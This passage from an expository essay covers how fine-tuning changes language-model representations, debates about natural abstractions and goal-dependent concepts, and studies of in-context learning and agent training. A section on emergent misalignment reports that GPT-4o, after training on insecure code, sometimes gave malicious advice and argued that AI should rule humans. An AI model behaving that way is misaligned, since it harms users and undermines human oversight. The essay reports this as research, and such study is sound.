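| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The two Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False", so their scores are less reliable. In the other models, post-training corrected the answers where the base model had failed to use what it represented. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models had no such failures to correct.

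Fine-tuning also changed the representation. Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones, apparently because it responded to whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained the same way ranked them correctly. The truth of negated statements was already available before fine-tuning, but the direction that separated true from false simple statements worked for negated ones only afterwards.

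In OLMo 2, much of the improvement from fine-tuning came from changes in how the model represented the statement. Copying only the statement's activity at layer 12 from the fine-tuned model into the base model produced 82% of the improvement. The figure was still 75% when the statement came before the question, where the question could not have affected how the model represented the statement. In the other three models tested, copying the statement's activity produced at most 19% to 45% of the improvement, depending on the model. In all four models, from about the middle of the network onwards, the improvement was in the activity at positions after the statement.

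The training data may explain why the two judgements moved in opposite directions. A search of the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a text came from a human or an AI. Data for Apertus showed the same pattern. A search for set phrases can miss requests with unusual wording and can't show which examples caused the change.

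### A training study with 2,000 labels

Laubrock therefore changed the training data directly. Every version of the experiment fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations. Some versions added about 2,000 judgements of whether German news articles came from a human or an AI, with either correct or random labels. The table gives the d′ of the resulting models' answers.

| Texts judged | Correct labels | Random labels | No added judgements |
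|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | 4.28 | 0.13 | −0.30 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Short chats | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on news and textbooks but made them worse than chance on chats. Probes fitted to the chats scored about as well as in the base model, so the representation of the chats had hardly changed. The features that distinguish AI-written news from human-written news give the wrong answer when applied to chats.

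To check this explanation, Laubrock fitted a probe to the base model's representations of news articles and applied it to each chat. The probe ranked the chats the wrong way round, with a d′ of −0.44. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. A classifier based only on the articles' words had a lower correlation, 0.32, with the answers of the models trained on correct labels. Fine-tuning apparently connected the answer to a signal the base model already represented, and the models then applied that signal to texts for which it was misleading.

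This resembles the drawings and fur in the linear example, except that training on one kind of input distorted the feature there. In this experiment, the text's features stayed much the same, but the examples taught the model to use them in a way that did not suit other texts. The experiment does not explain the original decline in OLMo 2, because fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce it. That fine-tuning used only about 2% of the official conversations and a method that changes fewer weights.

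### Emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning can have broader effects on behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice, or argued that AI should rule over humans, in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the misalignment, and what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions probably mattered.

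Researchers at OpenAI later used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause and found that a feature linked to toxic characters in text became more active after such training. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced similar misbehaviour, and training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. These findings fit the view that fine-tuning often puts existing features to new use. They also show why the resulting change can be large, because a feature shared by many kinds of conversation can spread the effect of a narrow objective to all of them.

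### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most of these results concern supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Many developers then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers that a program can check. In the study that removed directions from OLMo-2-7B, Li, Agrawal and colleagues also followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, through these three stages.

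They measured the effective number of directions in the last layer's representations,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i. Two directions with equal shares count as 2, while shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. The number rose during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and fell during reinforcement learning.

The model's behaviour narrowed as well. On competition mathematics problems, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to find a correct answer within 16 attempts, but less likely to find one within 256. It seems to have made rewarded solutions more common while reducing the variety of solutions. The researchers describe the link between geometry and behaviour as mainly correlational. The fall in the effective number of directions may also reflect a change of emphasis among directions rather than a loss of information.

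For the judgements that Laubrock studied, supervised fine-tuning had a larger effect than the training stages after it. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2's d′ went from −0.12 to −0.50 during supervised fine-tuning, then to −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after reinforcement learning. Apertus's d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and then stayed near zero. There were exceptions, such as a version of OLMo 3 whose answers about chats got worse only during DPO.

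Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), whom Li, Sen and colleagues cite, found that reinforcement learning changes only small parts of a language model's network. That would help explain why reinforcement learning has a limited effect on judgements it does not reward. But in Tülu, OLMo 2 and Apertus, reinforcement learning came after supervised fine-tuning had taught the model how to answer, and it used different examples. These comparisons therefore can't separate the effect of a reward from the effects of training order and data choice.

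## Whether general agents can form any concept a goal requires

Fine-tuning adapts a model to a new goal by changing its weights. People usually adapt to a new goal by learning about whatever it involves, and a sufficiently general AI system might do the same. The concepts it started with would then matter less, because it could form new ones as needed. Wentworth relies on this possibility in his reply to the objection that natural abstractions depend on goals.

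Soto had raised the objection because Wentworth favours a plan to find familiar concepts inside an AI system and use them to give its planning a new target. If training gives the system a goal about some obscure arrangement of molecules before anyone looks, its concepts may change to track that arrangement, and researchers might not recognise them. Checking repeatedly during training would help only if the concepts changed slowly enough for researchers to keep track of them.

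### Goals that become clear late

Wentworth replied that general intelligence helps with some goals because the agent doesn't know in advance what it will have to do. His example is a game in which players learn the winning condition late. Until then, a player can gather resources, information and tools that would help under almost any winning condition. A good player therefore tracks many features of the game, and can start tracking others once the winning condition is clear. Wentworth's repair of the Good Regulator theorem also has the goal revealed late.

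Wentworth expects any AI system capable enough to be dangerous or highly useful to be general in this sense. It would already track the most widely useful abstractions, probably including most general facts about people, but not facts about particular individuals. Like us, it could learn almost any other natural abstraction when it needed to. For example, someone who had never thought about how molecules are arranged could learn the concept by paying attention to it. An agent with a strange final goal would therefore share most of its concepts with us, and we could learn the rest.

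Soto restated the argument in terms of the senses. Human eyes can't see infrared light, but people built thermal cameras and now have concepts for what the cameras show. As two agents keep extending what they can measure, their original senses and goals should influence their concepts less and less. Soto found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for it.

### Having a concept and being able to acquire it

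Wentworth's reply combines a claim about the concepts general agents already use with one about the concepts they could acquire. An example from *Abstractions are not Natural* shows how much these concepts can differ. Two systems have identical goals and explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. The first may form a concept of blue that the second lacks. According to the essay, defenders of the hypothesis are likely to blame the camera. The essay argues that if they also make exceptions for different environments, computing limits and goals, the hypothesis will cover only systems that were alike to begin with.

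In a reply beneath the essay, Wentworth said that systems with different senses can still converge on the same concepts, but that the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before this happens. The system with the black-and-white camera could acquire the concept of blue if it could hold coloured filters over the lens. A blue object looks brighter through a blue filter than through a red one, so comparing the two pictures would reveal its colour. Without filters, or a reason to try them, the system would not acquire the concept.

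Wentworth expects convergence because, he argues, an agent has to use natural abstractions to reason both efficiently and correctly. Poor abstractions would give wrong predictions, and modeling every particle would give correct ones but might take exponentially more computation or data. Agents may use different natural abstractions, but he expects them to choose from the same discrete set rather than from a continuum of slightly different concepts.

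Even if this is right, goals can still determine which concepts an agent has ready. Suppose keeping a concept ready takes 1 unit of effort and forming it later takes 50. An agent with a 10% chance of needing the concept should keep it ready, because doing so saves an expected 5 units of later effort. An agent with a 1% chance would save only 0.5 units, so it does better to wait. Both agents can form the concept, but only the first has it ready, because its goals make it more likely to need it. This calculation leaves out the risk that an agent that waits may have discarded the observations it needs to form the concept.

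A concept can also be useful for predicting other agents that use it. In the essay's grid example, one system needs the concept "top half" and the other needs "rim". A commenter pointed out that if both played on the same board, each would have to predict the other's moves and should therefore learn the other's concept. An AI system that deals with people has a similar reason to learn human concepts, whatever its own goal is.

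### Concepts specific to a final goal

A commenter on Soto's post accepted that agents with different final goals may share instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, and therefore some concepts. But a final goal could be almost anything, and an agent may need additional concepts to represent it. For example, probably no one outside Judaism would arrive at the concept of kosher food unprompted. An AI system trying to predict human behaviour would have a reason to learn that concept, but people may find it harder to learn the concepts that belong to an AI system's final goal.

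But learning a concept from the world differs from working out a concept that another agent uses. In the gas example, almost every goal leads to the same few quantities. A richer environment has a huge number of valid abstractions at many levels of detail, and an agent with limited resources learns the few that serve its goals. An outsider who doesn't know those goals may have to learn a series of simpler concepts before understanding one of the agent's. People did learn to interpret the dances that honeybees use to indicate where food is, but it took researchers years of deliberate study. This is a problem for the plan to retarget an AI system, because researchers may have to identify its current goal before they can safely replace it.

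Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, expects AI thinking to be largely alien, but he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects much larger differences from human thinking in concepts that refer partly to the system itself, such as whether something is easy to understand.

The evidence on how much overlap to expect is indirect. Wentworth points out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. There are about a million ways to divide 20 objects into dogs and everything else. If each example rules out half the remaining possibilities, five examples are only enough to pick one out of 32. Babies must therefore have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. But babies have similar brains, senses and needs, so their agreement about what words mean is weak evidence about agents that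 differ in these respects. *An Ontology of Representations* makes a similar objection about AI systems, whose data reflects human instruments and theories.

### Concepts formed from a prompt

Researchers can use language models to test whether a system can form new concepts when it needs them, because these models can learn from a prompt while their weights stay fixed. This ability is called in-context learning.

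Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, a list of the words visited on a random walk between neighbouring cells. As the list grew, the model's average activity for each word shifted until the main directions of variation showed the grid's layout. In another test, the words formed a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The representations of these two words were close together in an early layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but nearly opposite in a late one.

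To measure the change, they used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activity for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 if they are not. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar representations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting valid steps. The model could have found some valid steps by copying pairs of words from earlier in the prompt, but copying did not explain how its accuracy rose.

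Sometimes the prompt added information to the model's representations, but the ordinary meanings learned in pretraining remained more prominent. When Park and colleagues placed the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order, the two strongest directions of variation in the representations still showed the normal order of the week. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth directions. With enough context, the model still predicted steps around the new ring well.

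Balcells and colleagues tested a more complicated concept. They gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters produced by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes on the language models' internal activity could then recover the beliefs an ideal observer would hold about the hidden state, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of process, this activity contained more information about those beliefs than the next-token probabilities did.

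The language models also used this information. When the researchers replaced the part of the activity that represented one belief with the pattern for another, the predictions generally shifted to match the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. It remains unclear whether the information that doesn't affect the next token influences later predictions. The probe scores also call for some caution, because probes could recover much about the most recent letters even when the letters were independent of one another. The researchers also chose processes the language models could predict well.

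### Concepts formed but not used

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) that a model may form a representation from a prompt and then fail to use it for anything new. They repeated the grid experiment with four open models. When the models continued the walk directly, they reliably chose a valid next word. When the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting markers came before the answer, they did much worse, even though their internal activity contained an equally good map of the grid.

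In a harder test, the prompt gave the walk and then several examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two cells below it. On the four-by-four grid, the open models answered correctly about 40% of the time. For a rule that moved one cell, choosing a neighbour at random would have been right 33% of the time. Some models scored over 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule but did not make good use of the map they had formed. The models' representations of the words also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than in the walk.

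Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models, leading models in 2025 that reason in writing before they answer. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but all failed on grids. When the coordinates were listed, both Gemini models scored almost perfectly.

Models also seem to represent the task itself in a usable form only briefly. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models several examples of a task, such as finding a word's opposite. They copied the activity at the colon just before the answer into a prompt without examples, and the model could then often do the task. Copying activity from other formatting tokens almost never worked, although a probe could identify the task at nearly all of them. If the prompt asked for several different tasks in a row, the copied activity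 supported only the first. The method copies activity from one token at one layer, so it can miss representations spread over several places. For two counting tasks, it recovered less than half of the model's normal accuracy.

If concepts can be this temporary, their dependence on goals may arise partly during use rather than training. A single set of weights could support a vast range of concepts, and the prompt would determine which become active. Two copies of one model might then use different concepts for different tasks, and a researcher who inspected a copy during one task could miss a concept that it forms during another.

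The evidence for this is incomplete. The experiments with grids and hidden Markov models varied the observations in the prompt, but a direct test would keep the observations the same and vary only the goal. In the earlier experiment with seven kinds of question about one map, changing the name of the task had almost no effect on how a network represented a city. Training still affects which concepts a model forms easily and which dominate, as the days of the week show. Dependence on the current task would therefore add to the effects of training without replacing them.

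### Games without instructions

Recent models are much better at learning and using the rules of an unfamiliar environment. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games that resemble Wentworth's example. The agent receives no instructions or stated objective, so it has to work out from experience how each game works and what counts as winning.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. When the test setup also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, it scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. Its notes recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it invented for each game. In a separate setup that let it run code, it began one maze game by writing a navigation program. It later added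 rules for combat and a model of moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Astra formed new concepts as the game required them, much as Wentworth describes.

Models differ in how well they can do this. On ARC Prize's *Results* page for November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%. Inkling scored 81.7% on the previous version of the test, which had no interactive games. Differences in setup may explain some of the gap, since preserving the hidden reasoning raised Astra's score at its low setting from 17.5% to 98.0%. What an agent can retain therefore affects how well it can build on what it learns.

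The games are still a limited test of Wentworth's claim. People designed them around basic concepts that humans share, and people can solve all of them. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. A high score is good evidence that a model can learn new combinations of familiar ideas, but weaker evidence that it could form a concept suited to a very strange goal, or that people could understand that concept.

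### Agents trained on long tasks

Developers who want general agents usually train them on many tasks. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the objective as choosing a policy to maximise

average over e and g of [r_g(s₀, a₀) + r_g(s₁, a₁) + … + r_g(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁)],

where e is an environment, g is a task, r_g is the reward for that task, and s and a are the state and action at each of T steps. The agent chooses each action from the task and the history of its observations and actions. Because the environment varies, the agent has to use its history to find out where it is and how things work there, which favours knowledge it can reuse. But the reward covers only what matters for the tasks in the average, and the developers choose those tasks.

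In both Zhu's formula and the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the agent knows its task from the start, which weakens Wentworth's argument. The argument still applies to subgoals that emerge during the task. For example, an agent asked to fix a program may not know at first which file contains the fault.

Training on task rewards may also leave an agent poor at predicting the results of its actions. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) reports that fine-tuning language-model agents on examples of looking ahead taught them to imitate the form of foresight without making well-grounded predictions. It proposes training the ability to predict first, then teaching the agent how to write its predictions down, and using rewards only at the end. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) also trains agents to predict what their actions will do, which can work like an auxiliary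 task.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agents have to drop some information on long tasks. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, trained agents to handle this limit by writing summaries. When an agent is about to run out of room, it summarises its work so far, then continues from the summary and usually its last two steps. Training rewards the summary and the agent's other actions according to whether the agent completes the task, and doesn't score the summary's quality separately.

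To see how much the summaries matter, the researchers kept the acting model fixed and changed the model that wrote them. The success rate on a set of real software problems ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. With the new training, GLM-4.5-Air solved 66.4%, 6.6 percentage points more than the base model with untrained summaries. The developers of GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, included the method in its training.

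These summaries are likely to depend on the goal even if the network's own concepts are broad. Suppose an agent is repairing a payment system and notices an unrelated security flaw. Recording the flaw takes up space and doesn't help with the repair, so the reward gives the agent no reason to do it. If its next task is to find security flaws, the agent will still have the concept of a security flaw but may no longer have a record of this one. Training on tasks with subgoals that emerge late should encourage broader summaries. The experiments measured only success on the tasks, so they don't show how much unrelated information the trained summaries keep.

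An agent can avoid some of this loss by storing the original material elsewhere. *Memex(RL)* (2026) trains agents to move material into an external archive, keep a short index to it, and retrieve items when they become relevant. The agent can then decide later which details matter. But the reward still influences what it archives, and the training penalises oversized entries, so an agent may never store a detail that seems useless for its current task.
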